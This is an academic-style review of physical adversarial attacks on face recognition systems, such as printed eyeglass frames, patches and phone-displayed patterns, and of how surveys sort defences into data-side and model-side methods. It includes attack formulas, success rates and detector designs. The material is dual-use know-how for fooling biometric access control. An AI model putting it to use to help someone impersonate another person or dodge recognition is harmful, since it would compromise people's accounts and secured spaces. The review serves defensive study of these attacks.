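# Data-side and model-side defences against physical adversarial examples, and what the distinction means for face recognition

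## Physical adversarial examples and how a face recognition system meets them

A physical adversarial example is an object, accessory or light pattern that causes a computer vision model to make an error when a camera photographs it. Examples can include a stop sign with a specially designed sticker, or printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Such objects matter most where the model controls access to something, like a phone, a bank account or a border gate. Face recognition now does this on a large scale. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use it every day. Researchers have proposed two kinds of defence, one acting on the image and one on the model. Judging either kind requires some knowledge of what an attacker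 can change and what happens to that change between the scene and the system's decision.

### Altered pixels and altered scenes

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a score for each possible answer. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a wrong answer gets the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that the alteration can be barely perceptible. They also found that the same alteration can make a second network err, even one trained on different images.

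*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why changes too small to see can affect a neural network. Much of the network's computation consists of multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the sum. The total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007 (under two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the sum rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would barely change the sum, because its ups and downs cancel. The weakness did not disappear with the networks of that decade. A theoretical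 paper from 2026 is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

All of this concerns digital adversarial examples, where the attacker alters the pixels after capture:

x_adv = x + δ

Here x is the original image and δ is a perturbation that may change every pixel, but only by a small amount. To use it, the attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the model, which somebody standing in front of a door camera does not have. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which happen after camera imaging, from physical attacks, which happen before it.

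The physical attacker therefore works under a different constraint. She can alter her own face or what she wears on it, but not the wall behind her. Within the area she controls, though, she need not keep the change small, only unsuspicious. The usual formula for such an adversarial patch is

x_adv = (1 − M)·x + M·p

where p is the patch and M is a mask, a grid of the same size as the image that holds 1 where the patch covers the face and 0 everywhere else. Take a grey image of only four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and let the patch cover the two pixels where glasses would sit.

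| Pixel | x (original) | M (mask) | p (patch) | x_adv (result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 180 | 0 | 40 | 180 |
| Left rim | 90 | 1 | 255 | 255 |
| Right rim | 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chin | 170 | 0 | 40 | 170 |

For the left rim the sum is (1 − 1)·90 + 1·255 = 255, so the patch replaces the face. For the forehead it is (1 − 0)·180 + 0·40 = 180, so the patch's value there has no effect. Two pixels are unchanged. The left rim has changed by 165 steps, whereas an imperceptible digital perturbation might be limited to two.

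Pasting eyeglass frames into an image file, without printing or wearing them, simulates a physical attack. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defends this practice because it is much faster and errs on the side of caution, since a pasted patch faces fewer constraints than a printed one. A defence that withstands the pasted version should therefore also withstand the printed one, but only to the extent that the simulation includes everything an attacker could do with a real object.

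### What printing and the camera do to an attack

A physical adversarial example goes through two steps that a digital perturbation skips, and both lose information. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call them manufacturing, in which someone makes the pattern into a physical object, and re-sampling, in which a camera turns that object back into pixels.

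Printers can produce only part of the range of colours that a screen can show, and they shift many of the colours they do produce. The result also depends on the paper, because a smoother surface holds ink better. In a 2016 experiment reported in *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues perturbed whole faces digitally and achieved every goal they set, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so an invisible perturbation would be lost.

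The pattern then changes when a camera photographs it. Distance shrinks it, an oblique angle skews it, and the curve of a cheek or forehead bends it. Lighting changes its colours, and the lens and sensor blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and add noise. A pattern that works in one photograph may therefore fail in another taken a step to the left.

Attackers allow for this partly by keeping to smooth patterns in printable colours. The more important idea is to stop designing for one photograph. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named it expectation over transformation. The designer chooses a set T of transformations that stand in for real conditions, such as rotations, changes of scale, changes of brightness and camera noise. A computer then searches for the altered input x′ that does best on average over all of them:

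maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer y after transformation t. The second term, with weight λ, penalises differences in appearance from the original x. For example, suppose sticker A gets a probability of 0.99 in one of three viewing conditions and 0.05 in the other two, while sticker B gets 0.70 in all three. The average log probability is about −2.0 for A and −0.36 for B, so the search selects B, although A has a higher probability in its best condition.

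The method worked on real objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface texture and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave some other wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso got that label in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, though two objects are a small sample.

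The wider the range of conditions the pattern must survive, the larger the perturbation it needs, so robust physical attacks tend to be visible, which gives defenders something to look for. Later work on faces has kept the principle of designing for varied conditions and improved the simulation. Face3DAdv, reviewed in *Face De-Identification* (2026), reconstructs the whole face in three dimensions, with its shape, texture, viewpoint and lighting, and concentrates on the transformations that matter most.

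### From the camera to the decision

The attacked image has to pass through the rest of the system. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the system as a camera, a pre-processing module and a recognition model. Dividing it slightly more finely helps when discussing defences.

A face detector finds the face in the camera image, and an alignment step crops, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard places. The crop is often small, and several widely used models take 112 by 112 pixels. The recognition model turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically hundreds of them) that describes the face. Developers train the model to give similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The system then compares the new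 embedding with a stored one and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Face recognition systems commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Suppose the stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.7. A fresh photograph with embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the door opens. If adversarial glasses move the embedding to (1, 0), the score is 0.6 and the door stays shut. The face detector may be unaffected, since it is usually a separate component and the picture still contains a face.

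Face verification compares one face with one stored face, as a phone or passport gate does, while identification compares one face with a whole gallery. The distinction between closed-set and open-set recognition matters more for judging a defence. In a closed-set system, everyone the system will have to name was in the training data, so recognition is ordinary classification with one class per person. An open-set system compares faces of people the model may never have seen, using only the similarity of their embeddings. Phones and border gates need open-set recognition because nobody retrains the model for each new owner or traveller. Tong and colleagues attacked five face recognition systems and found the open-set ones more vulnerable. Success in protecting a closed-set classifier is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear that a defence would work on a phone.

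Raising the threshold can reduce false acceptances, but it can also cause the system to reject more genuine pairs. Suppose a tester has ten impostor pairs (photographs of two different people) with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.58, and five genuine pairs with scores of 0.45, 0.55, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts one of the ten impostor pairs, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 10%. It also accepts four of the five genuine pairs, so the true acceptance rate (TAR) is 80% at a FAR of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 excludes every impostor pair but lowers the TAR to 60%. A TAR therefore means little without the corresponding FAR.

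Real systems work at far stricter settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms on large collections of photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best of them on March 30, 2026 missed one genuine pair of mugshots in 500 at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million (a TAR of 99.8% at a FAR of 0.0001%). When kiosk images are matched against visa photographs, misses rise to about one in 30. Some sources, such as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, instead give the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs missed.

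The false accept rate (FAR) is measured by comparing photographs of different people, none of whom is trying to fool the system. A FAR of one in a million therefore does not measure how often someone wearing adversarial glasses would succeed.

### Attackers, and the eyeglass frames

Attacks on a face recognition system aim at either dodging or impersonation. Dodging means avoiding recognition as oneself, which in an open-set system requires pushing one's own score below the threshold. Impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person, so the score against that person's stored face has to rise above the threshold. Impersonation is generally harder, since any wrong answer is enough for dodging. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. It depends on the threshold, so rates from two papers are seldom directly comparable.

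Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither and can at most submit images and observe the results. Black-box attackers often build the attack on a substitute model, and it sometimes transfers to the target, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples can. For attackers with partial knowledge, Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's architecture helps significantly more than knowing its training data.

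The standard example is still the eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016. They printed a colour pattern on glossy paper, fixed it to ordinary glasses, and attacked two closed-set networks, one that could name 10 people and one that could name 143. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of images. Impersonation of randomly chosen targets succeeded in 16% to 100%, but in two of the six attempts the success rate fell to zero once the networks had to exceed a confidence threshold before naming anybody. One wearer could not dodge the smaller network until he put on larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspected that this was because he was the only person with glasses in its training data. The experiment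 showed that worn attacks were possible, but it did not show that they were easy, because it was a white-box attack with only three wearers in steady light.

Since then, researchers have attacked face recognition with stickers, make-up, 3D-printed masks and projected light (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026). In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing how it worked, a black-box attack. Five volunteers stood in front of the camera, each holding a phone near the mouth that displayed an adversarial patch. Over 125 trials per method, the better variant of the attack made the camera misidentify the volunteer 56% of the time, against 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks. A blank screen or a random pattern had no such effect, so the phone was not simply hiding the face. Five people and one camera are too few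 to show how vulnerable such products are in general, but the attack succeeded well above chance in this test.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, to defeat the defence and the model together. This requires more than white-box access to the recognition model alone, because an attacker who knows every parameter of that model may still fail if a filter in front of it removes the patch. An adaptive attacker also knows about the filter and designs a patch to get past it. Tong and colleagues note that many defences against digital attacks failed against adaptive ones. Careful testing in the physical world now makes this distinction too. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which tests printed shirts and trousers against systems that detect people, marks which of its defences faced an adaptive attack.

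Data-side defences act on the input. They either detect the attack so that the system can reject the image, or remove it so that recognition can go ahead. Model-side defences, such as adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee, change the recognition model so that the same attack affects its output less.

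## How defences are sorted into data-side and model-side

Two surveys by separate teams set out this division in detail. Jiakai Wang and colleagues (2023) cover physical adversarial examples in general, including attacks on road-sign and speech recognition, while Mingsi Wang and colleagues (2024) cover only face recognition. Both surveys sort defences by whether they act on the data or the model, but they use different headings and classify two methods differently.

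### The headings in the two surveys

Jiakai Wang and colleagues call the two sides "data-end" and "model-end" and divide each into three. Their data-end defences are detecting, denoising (which most later authors call purification) and prompting, which adds a helpful pattern to offset the attack. Local Gradients Smoothing, an early denoising method, finds the regions where brightness changes most sharply and flattens them.

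Among model-side defences, adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. Model modification changes the structure of the network. BlurNet, for instance, inserts a filter after the first layer to remove the rapid variations that attacks tend to introduce. PatchGuard uses units that each respond to only a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few of them. Certified robustness methods come with a mathematical guarantee.

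Mingsi Wang and colleagues keep four of these six headings and drop prompting and model modification.

| Heading | Jiakai Wang and colleagues (2023) | Mingsi Wang and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Data side: detection | 6 | 8 |
| Data side: denoising or purification | 4 | 3 |
| Data side: prompting | 6 | no heading |
| Model side: adversarial training | 5 | 3 |
| Model side: model modification | 8 | no heading |
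| Model side: certified defence | 7 | 5 |

The general survey has 36 entries for 35 works, because PatchZero, which finds a patch and sets its pixels to zero, appears under both detecting and denoising. The face survey has 19 works, 11 on the data side and 8 on the model side. Five of the 8 are certified defences that also appear in the general survey, which lists four as work on image classification and one as work on object detection. Mingsi Wang and colleagues say that researchers have seldom applied such defences to faces, perhaps because face models are complex and face data high-dimensional, and that they include them to encourage others to try. Without these five, the face survey has 11 data-side works and 3 model-side works. These counts show where research on faces has gone, but not which side works better.

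The face survey drops two of the general survey's headings, model modification and prompting. The general survey lists face recognition as a task for only four works: SentiNet and TaintRadar, which are detection methods, and DIFFender and UniFAD, which it places under model modification. The face survey moved DIFFender and UniFAD to the data side, and none of the other six works under model modification had face recognition as a listed task. Prompting had no face recognition work at all, but that alone does not explain why its heading was dropped, because the face survey kept the certified defence heading based on five works from other fields.

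### Adversarial prompting

The idea behind prompting comes from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, who noticed that the designer of a vision system sometimes controls the objects as well as the model. A drone operator owns the landing pad, and a factory can alter the surface of the parts that its robots handle. The operator could paint the pad bright yellow, but that choice rests on what people find easy to see. Salman and colleagues instead let a computer search for the pattern that helps the model most, which amounts to running an attack in reverse:

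attack: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

help: choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the model, x the image, y its correct label and δ the added pattern. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If a pattern raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11.

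To make a helpful patch, the computer takes a training image and pastes the patch for that image's class onto it at a random position and angle. It calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss and changes the pixels to lower the loss. It repeats this with new images until the loss stops falling. A patch covering 5% of the image raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 26.3% on ordinary photographs, and by an average of 31.7 percentage points on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. In a simulator, a drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with such a pattern.

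The hazards in these tests were accidental, such as snow, fog and image noise. *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022) applied the idea to deliberate attacks as well. Its method, which it already calls a "data-end defense", is to stick helpful patches around objects such as traffic signs. The patches improved accuracy by more than 20% on average against both corruption and attack. The general survey shares several authors with this paper, which may be why it gives prompting a separate heading.

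Mingsi Wang and colleagues give no reason for leaving prompting out of their review of defences, so the following explanation is an inference. Prompting depends on the object's owner wanting the system to recognise it correctly, as a highway authority wants cars to read its signs. In face recognition the object is a person, who may be the attacker. An impostor at a bank's camera will not wear a sticker that helps the system recognise them, and neither will somebody trying to dodge a watch list. Honest customers might, but the sticker would protect the bank only if the system turned away everyone without one, and it would then be serving as a badge.

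Badges can also be copied. A helpful patch is designed to raise the score for a given person, so a thief who printed a copy might be able to use it to impersonate that person. Open-set recognition adds another difficulty, because Salman and colleagues train one patch per class, but a phone's face model has no fixed classes. Using one pattern for everybody may not solve this, since the general survey reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found a universal pattern ineffective and turned to one per class.

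These objections apply to patterns that the photographed person has to wear, but not to patterns that the system adds after capture. *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* suggests this second approach as future work. Wei and colleagues describe a method of this type for detecting people, which uses a pre-trained "defensive frame" to counteract adversarial patches, and they classify it as image smoothing. Some form of prompting could therefore still be useful for faces, though the per-class problem would remain.

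### Methods that change sides

Ten works appear in both surveys, which put eight of them on the same side and differ on DIFFender and UniFAD.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to find an adversarial patch and repaint the area under it. UniFAD detects several kinds of face attack at once. Jiakai Wang and colleagues define model modification as changing a model's structure to make it more robust, and neither method does that to a recognition model. Placing them on the model side makes sense only if "the model" means the whole system, including anything in front of the recogniser. On that reading, every filter would count as model-side and the data side would be almost empty, so the face survey's placement is better.

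Both surveys classify PatchCleanser as model-side because they count it as a certified defence, but it fits their definitions of a data-side defence. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the classifier's predictions. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that the method works with any image classifier because the masking takes place in the image.

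Certification is evidence in the form of a proof, and certified defences can act at different points in the system. Chiang and colleagues obtained the first certified defence against patches by changing the model, training the classifier in a special way. PatchCleanser masks the input image. DetectorGuard, a certified defence for object detection, checks an ordinary detector's output against that of a more robust predictor and raises an alarm if the detector has not accounted for something the predictor found.

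Three questions sort these cases more reliably than the headings do. Does the defence change the image before it reaches the protected model? Does it change that model's weights or layers? Does the system reject an attacked input or still give an answer? The table applies these questions to the three disputed methods and two others. DOA is a form of adversarial training that pastes rectangles onto the training images. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to a network that detects people.

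| Method | Changes the image? | Changes the protected model? | Rejects or answers? | Where surveys put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | No | Yes | Answers | Adversarial training in both Wang surveys |
| DIFFender | Yes | No | Answers | Model modification (2023), purification (2024) |
| PatchCleanser | Yes | No | Answers | Certified defence in both Wang surveys |
| UniFAD | No | No | Rejects | Model modification (2023), detection (2024) |
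| Ad-YOLO | No | Yes | Answers, and marks the patch | Detecting (2023), architecture modification (Wei and colleagues) |

DIFFender and PatchCleanser have the same answers to every sorting question, and differ only in that PatchCleanser comes with a proof of robustness. The general survey counts Ad-YOLO as a data-end defence because it detects patches, but it does so by changing the protected network, which makes it closer to DOA than to UniFAD. Some methods need two rows, such as RADAP, which the face survey lists under detection although it also makes the recognition model better at handling partly covered faces.

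An operator who has bought a closed recognition model cannot retrain it as DOA requires, but could in principle put a purifier or a detector in front of it. The effect of rejecting a suspicious face depends on what the attacker wants. Rejection stops an impostor from unlocking a phone without the passcode. But for someone trying to evade a watch list, a rejected image may be as good as a wrong match, unless the alarm brings a guard.

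The classification also affects arguments about which side is better. Jiakai Wang and colleagues consider the model end more realistic in theory because it "fundamentally solves the problem" of vulnerable models. This reason doesn't apply to DIFFender or PatchCleanser, which the survey lists at the model end, because both leave the underlying model as vulnerable as before. It isn't clearly true of adversarial training either, since Mingsi Wang and colleagues consider it uncertain how well model-side defences generalise, especially to unknown attacks.

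Speed is a more modest reason to prefer changing the model. Wei and colleagues note that processing the image first is often slow. *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on defending face recognition against edits made with generative models, points out that adversarial training adds nothing to the time a model takes to run. Adversarial training does make training slower.

### Other ways of dividing the field

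Wei and colleagues, in the January 2026 version of their survey, sort defences by when they act. They count 16 works on pre-processing, 30 on in-processing and one on post-processing. The post-processing work checks the model's answer. If the model reports a stop sign, the check tests whether the sign has eight sides and the word "Stop" on it, then combines the findings by logical rules. This check changes neither the image nor the recognition model, so it doesn't fit naturally on the data side or the model side. Neither does raising a face system's match threshold, which can make impersonation harder.

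They also separate empirical defences, which rest on experiments, from certifiable ones, and apply this distinction across all the stages. That avoids the problem with PatchCleanser, at least in principle. In practice, their summary table marks 12 of 31 defences as certifiable but puts none of these under pre-processing, and there are still borderline cases. The table lists (De)randomized Smoothing as in-processing, while the text introduces it as pre-processing. This defence classifies many copies of an image, each mostly blanked out, and takes a vote. The table lists DIFFender as pre-processing, but the text also mentions it under architecture modification. They class BlurNet as pre-processing, although its filter acts inside the network and the general survey puts it under model modification.

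Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) use a simpler division in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*. In effect, they call a defence robust optimization if it changes how the network is trained or built, and preprocessing if it leaves the network alone and works on the images. Under this rule, DIFFender, UniFAD and PatchCleanser would count as preprocessing, while DOA and BlurNet would count as robust optimization. Of the 11 works in their summary of common methods, two are robust optimization and nine are preprocessing.

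Kilany and Mahfouz use "purification" more narrowly than Mingsi Wang and colleagues do. Kilany and Mahfouz apply the term only to cleaning images that a detector has flagged, and they call it removal when every input is transformed, attacked or not. The distinction matters for honest users, who are nearly all of a face system's users. Altering every photograph risks blurring details that tell one person from another, so the system may reject more genuine users. Cleaning only flagged images avoids much of that risk, but it leaves in place any attack the detector misses.

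Chattopadhyay and colleagues sort defences by more than one principle. Their categories for image classification are model modification, re-training, pre-processing, defences against patches, and a category for the rest. The patch category is based on the type of attack, while model modification, re-training and pre-processing are based on what the defender does, so a method can belong in two categories. Meta adversarial training, which trains a model together with the patches used against it, falls under re-training for image classification and under model modification for object detection. ADNet is also listed under model modification, even though it is a detector that operates as an independent module.

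*StyleAT* lists five kinds of defence for face recognition: detecting attacks, filtering them out, smoothing the boundaries between classes, verifying robustness against particular adversaries, and adversarial training. It does not divide them into data-side and model-side. Prompting is missing here as well.

### Whether physical defences are a separate kind

The two main surveys also disagree about whether defending against printed or worn attacks differs from defending against altered pixels. Jiakai Wang and colleagues say that digital and physical defences differ little technically, though physical ones must pay more attention to real conditions. Mingsi Wang and colleagues introduce physical defences as "unlike" digital ones because they target attacks that somebody could carry out in the world, such as a patch on part of the face.

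Techniques for defending against digital attacks can carry over to physical ones. Mingsi Wang and colleagues describe DOA's adversarial training as similar to that used against digital attacks, with pasted rectangles in place of faint noise. But a defence built for faint changes across the whole image may do nothing against a strong change in one region. Feature squeezing, a defence against digital adversarial examples that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe, reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. If it rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 16, then 90 and 92 both become 96, which removes a perturbation of two levels. A patch that has changed a pixel from 90 to 255 is hardly affected.

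This difference is more between patches and faint noise than between the physical and digital worlds, since an attacker can also paste a patch into an image file. Research practice also suggests this, as researchers tested 22 of the 31 defences in the summary by Wei and colleagues only on digital images. Wei and colleagues defend the practice on much the same grounds as Tong and colleagues, that a pasted patch is generally a stronger attack than a physical one.

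Kilany and Mahfouz instead class eyeglasses worn to deceive a system as spoof attacks, along with 3D masks and replayed videos, and reserve "adversarial perturbation" for noise too faint to notice. Under this classification, defending against adversarial glasses would involve presentation attack detection as well as the recognition model.

Attacks that use projected light or 3D-printed objects do not fit well into any of these schemes. Wei and colleagues found too little research on defending against them to review it systematically, so most of the physical defences in these surveys are defences against patches.

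## The case for detecting and rejecting attacked faces

The patterned glasses frames that Sharif and colleagues printed for their attack covered about 6.5% of the face image, so the pattern had to outweigh everything else the model could see. The case for detection is that a pattern with such unusual influence leaves traces in the model's calculations. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) describe their detector, *SentiNet*, as turning a weakness of the model into a strength, because it uses the model's sensitivity to a patch to find the patch.

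Detection also has practical advantages. Training a robust model takes a lot of computing, doesn't stop every attack, and doesn't protect a model already in use, according to *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021). A detector can run alongside an existing recogniser without changing its weights.

### Testing the region behind the answer

SentiNet runs after the model has classified an image. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a banana as a toaster because somebody has put a patch beside the banana. SentiNet applies Grad-CAM, which traces the answer back through the network's last layers and draws a heat map of the image areas that contributed to it. SentiNet keeps every area hotter than 15% of the maximum. Some of that area may belong to the banana, so SentiNet also cuts the image into segments, runs the model on each, and takes the two most confident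 answers other than "toaster". It then subtracts the heat maps for those answers, which leaves mainly the area that supports only "toaster".

SentiNet then pastes this area onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model now calls toasters. A large harmless object could also change many predictions by covering up the images, so SentiNet pastes random noise in the same shape and records the model's average confidence. For example, a patch might turn 95 of the 100 images into toasters, while noise of that size leaves the average confidence at 0.9. A big piece of a real toaster might turn 60 into toasters, but noise in its place would cut the confidence to 0.3. SentiNet fits a curve to these two measurements for clean images and rejects any image that falls too far beyond it.

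Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. Their detector, SentiNet, caught the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of 610 clean ones. With a majority vote over every ten frames, it made no mistakes on either video. Their only test on faces used a model whose weights an attacker had altered so that a small square in the corner of the picture made it answer "A.J. Buckley", an actor. The square worked in 368 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet caught 365 of these, with one false alarm among 400 clean photographs. The face test is weak evidence about adversarial glasses, because the attacker had trained the model to respond to the square.

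SentiNet pastes a suspicious area onto other images to check whether it works there too, but glasses for impersonation need to work only on the wearer's face. TaintRadar, built by Li and colleagues, covers this case by removing the suspicious area instead. If that area caused a false identification, the false name should fall far down the model's list once the area is removed. A correct name should fall less because the identification relies on several parts of the face.

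Blanking out the most influential area proved too crude, because honest answers also fall a long way when that area covers most of the face. TaintRadar therefore takes several steps:

1. It fills the area with a neutral pattern (for faces, the average of many faces), runs the model again and notes which names gained the most. These are the names that the area had been holding down.
2. For each of these names, it maps the part of the image that held the name down, and keeps only the overlap between the maps. In an attacked image the maps tend to coincide on the patch. In an honest image they scatter, so the overlap is small.
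3. It fills in the overlap and checks how far the original name has dropped.

In the face tests, TaintRadar compared 13 names and rejected a photograph if the original name fell by more than 13 places. A photograph would therefore pass if its original name slipped from first to fourth, but not if it dropped to 200th.

Li and colleagues tested TaintRadar on VGG-Face, a 2015 network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. They pasted adversarial glasses onto photographs of 20 people to make the network classify them all as A.J. Buckley. Of 1,000 altered photographs, 978 fooled the network. TaintRadar caught 73.4% of these and wrongly rejected 5.5% of 200 clean photographs. SentiNet, which they rebuilt for comparison, caught 0.7%. Its designers never claimed it could catch patches that work on only one person, but an impostor trying to unlock someone else's phone needs that kind of patch.

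TaintRadar did better on patches in ordinary scenes, where it usually detected more than 90% of them. Li and colleagues explain that VGG-Face relies heavily on the region around the eyes even in photographs without an attack, so an attack there stands out less.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to recognise three of the authors and 140 celebrities, then put glasses on those three authors. TaintRadar caught 79.8% of the frames in which the glasses fooled the network. This figure depends almost entirely on two wearers, because the glasses worked in only 19 of the third wearer's 386 frames. Li and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this test.

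TaintRadar doesn't transfer directly to a phone because it measures how far a name falls in a ranked list, and an open-set system that compares a face with one enrolled owner has no such list. A designer could supply one, perhaps by adding a gallery of strangers' faces, but these experiments don't test that.

### Comparing two models' answers

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, looked for a different sign of attack. They assumed that a model recognises an ordinary photograph mainly through neurons (the units that make up a network) that respond to features people can name, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and that an attack works through other neurons. Their detector, AmI, runs the photograph through the original face model and through a modified copy that relies more on the nameable features. If the two answers differ, it rejects the photograph.

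To find the neurons tied to the nose, for example, AmI replaces the nose in one photograph with other people's noses and records which neurons change by more than the median for their layer. Then it pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change by no more than the median. Neurons that meet both conditions depend on the nose and little else. AmI repeats this for ten photographs and keeps the neurons chosen by a majority vote, which leaves fewer than 20 per feature in any layer.

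The copy needs no training. AmI changes the value v of each neuron as the photograph passes through:

feature neuron: v′ = 1.15·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(60σ)))·v

other neuron, if v is above μ: v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(100σ))·v

Here μ, σ and min are the mean, standard deviation and smallest value of the feature neurons in that layer. With μ = 5, σ = 2 and min = 1, a feature neuron at 8 rises to about 9.7, and a non-feature neuron at 8 falls to about 7.9. These small shifts accumulate over many layers.

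Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face with 100 altered images per attack. It caught 85% of attacks with simulated glasses and 97% to 98% of those with square patches, and wrongly rejected 9.9% of clean photographs. Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of brightness levels, caught 58% to 73% of the glasses attacks and wrongly rejected 23.3% of clean photographs. Most of AmI's success came from turning neurons down, which alone caught 71% to 76% of the glasses attacks, while turning the feature neurons up caught only 16% to 19%.

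*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) points out that AmI checks only whether the two versions of the model give different answers. An attack that pushes both versions to the same wrong name will therefore pass.

SentiNet, TaintRadar and AmI leave the original model's weights unchanged, but they have to read its internal values. An operator who has bought a closed product would need the vendor's help to add these detectors, which somewhat weakens the practical argument for detection.

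### Learning what an attack looks like

A separate network that takes only the photograph as input can avoid this problem. Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, trained a network on clean photographs and on photographs with simulated adversarial hats and glasses. Their detector cuts each photograph into nine blocks at random positions, enlarges every block to full size and classifies each one separately. It rejects the face if it flags any block.

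Dividing the image into blocks makes an attack harder because every affected block has to get past the detector. If the glasses fall in three blocks and each independently has a 70% chance of passing, all three pass only 34% of the time. But checking more blocks also raises the chance of a false alarm. Under the same assumption, a 0.5% false alarm rate per block becomes about 4.4% over nine blocks, so the network has to be very accurate on unattacked faces.

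It was accurate in these tests. Xie and colleagues used one photograph of each person in the VGG-Face dataset and attacked ArcFace, a widely used open-set recogniser, with attempts at both dodging and impersonation. The random-block detectors caught all 1,052 hats and all 1,052 pairs of glasses, and wrongly rejected at most 0.6% of clean photographs. (Their tables use "false acceptance rate" for the share of attacks let through, which is a different quantity from the FAR of a face matcher.)

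A plain detector that took the whole photograph as input did nearly as well, so the blocks contributed little to the result. The result may be due in large part to the test, which used attacks made by the same procedure as the training examples. When the hats targeted a smaller recogniser not used in training, the whole-image detector missed 16% of them and the block detectors missed none. The blocks also helped when the attacker had the detector's parameters, although 59% of hats and 36.5% of glasses still got through.

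The results so far, on attacks designed without regard to the detector, are as follows.

| Detector | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Corner square, face model altered by the attacker | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| SentiNet | Printed patch beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |
| SentiNet, rebuilt by Li and colleagues | Simulated glasses | 0.7% | 2% |
| TaintRadar | Simulated glasses | 73.4% | 5.5% |
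| TaintRadar | Glasses worn by three people | 79.8% | Not reported |
| AmI | Simulated glasses | 85% | 9.9% |
| Random blocks | Simulated glasses | 100% | 0% to 0.6% |

The trained detector seems to do much better in the table, but SentiNet, TaintRadar and AmI were not given examples of attacks in advance. They rely on effects that a patch should have whatever it looks like, while a trained detector may have learned what particular patches look like.

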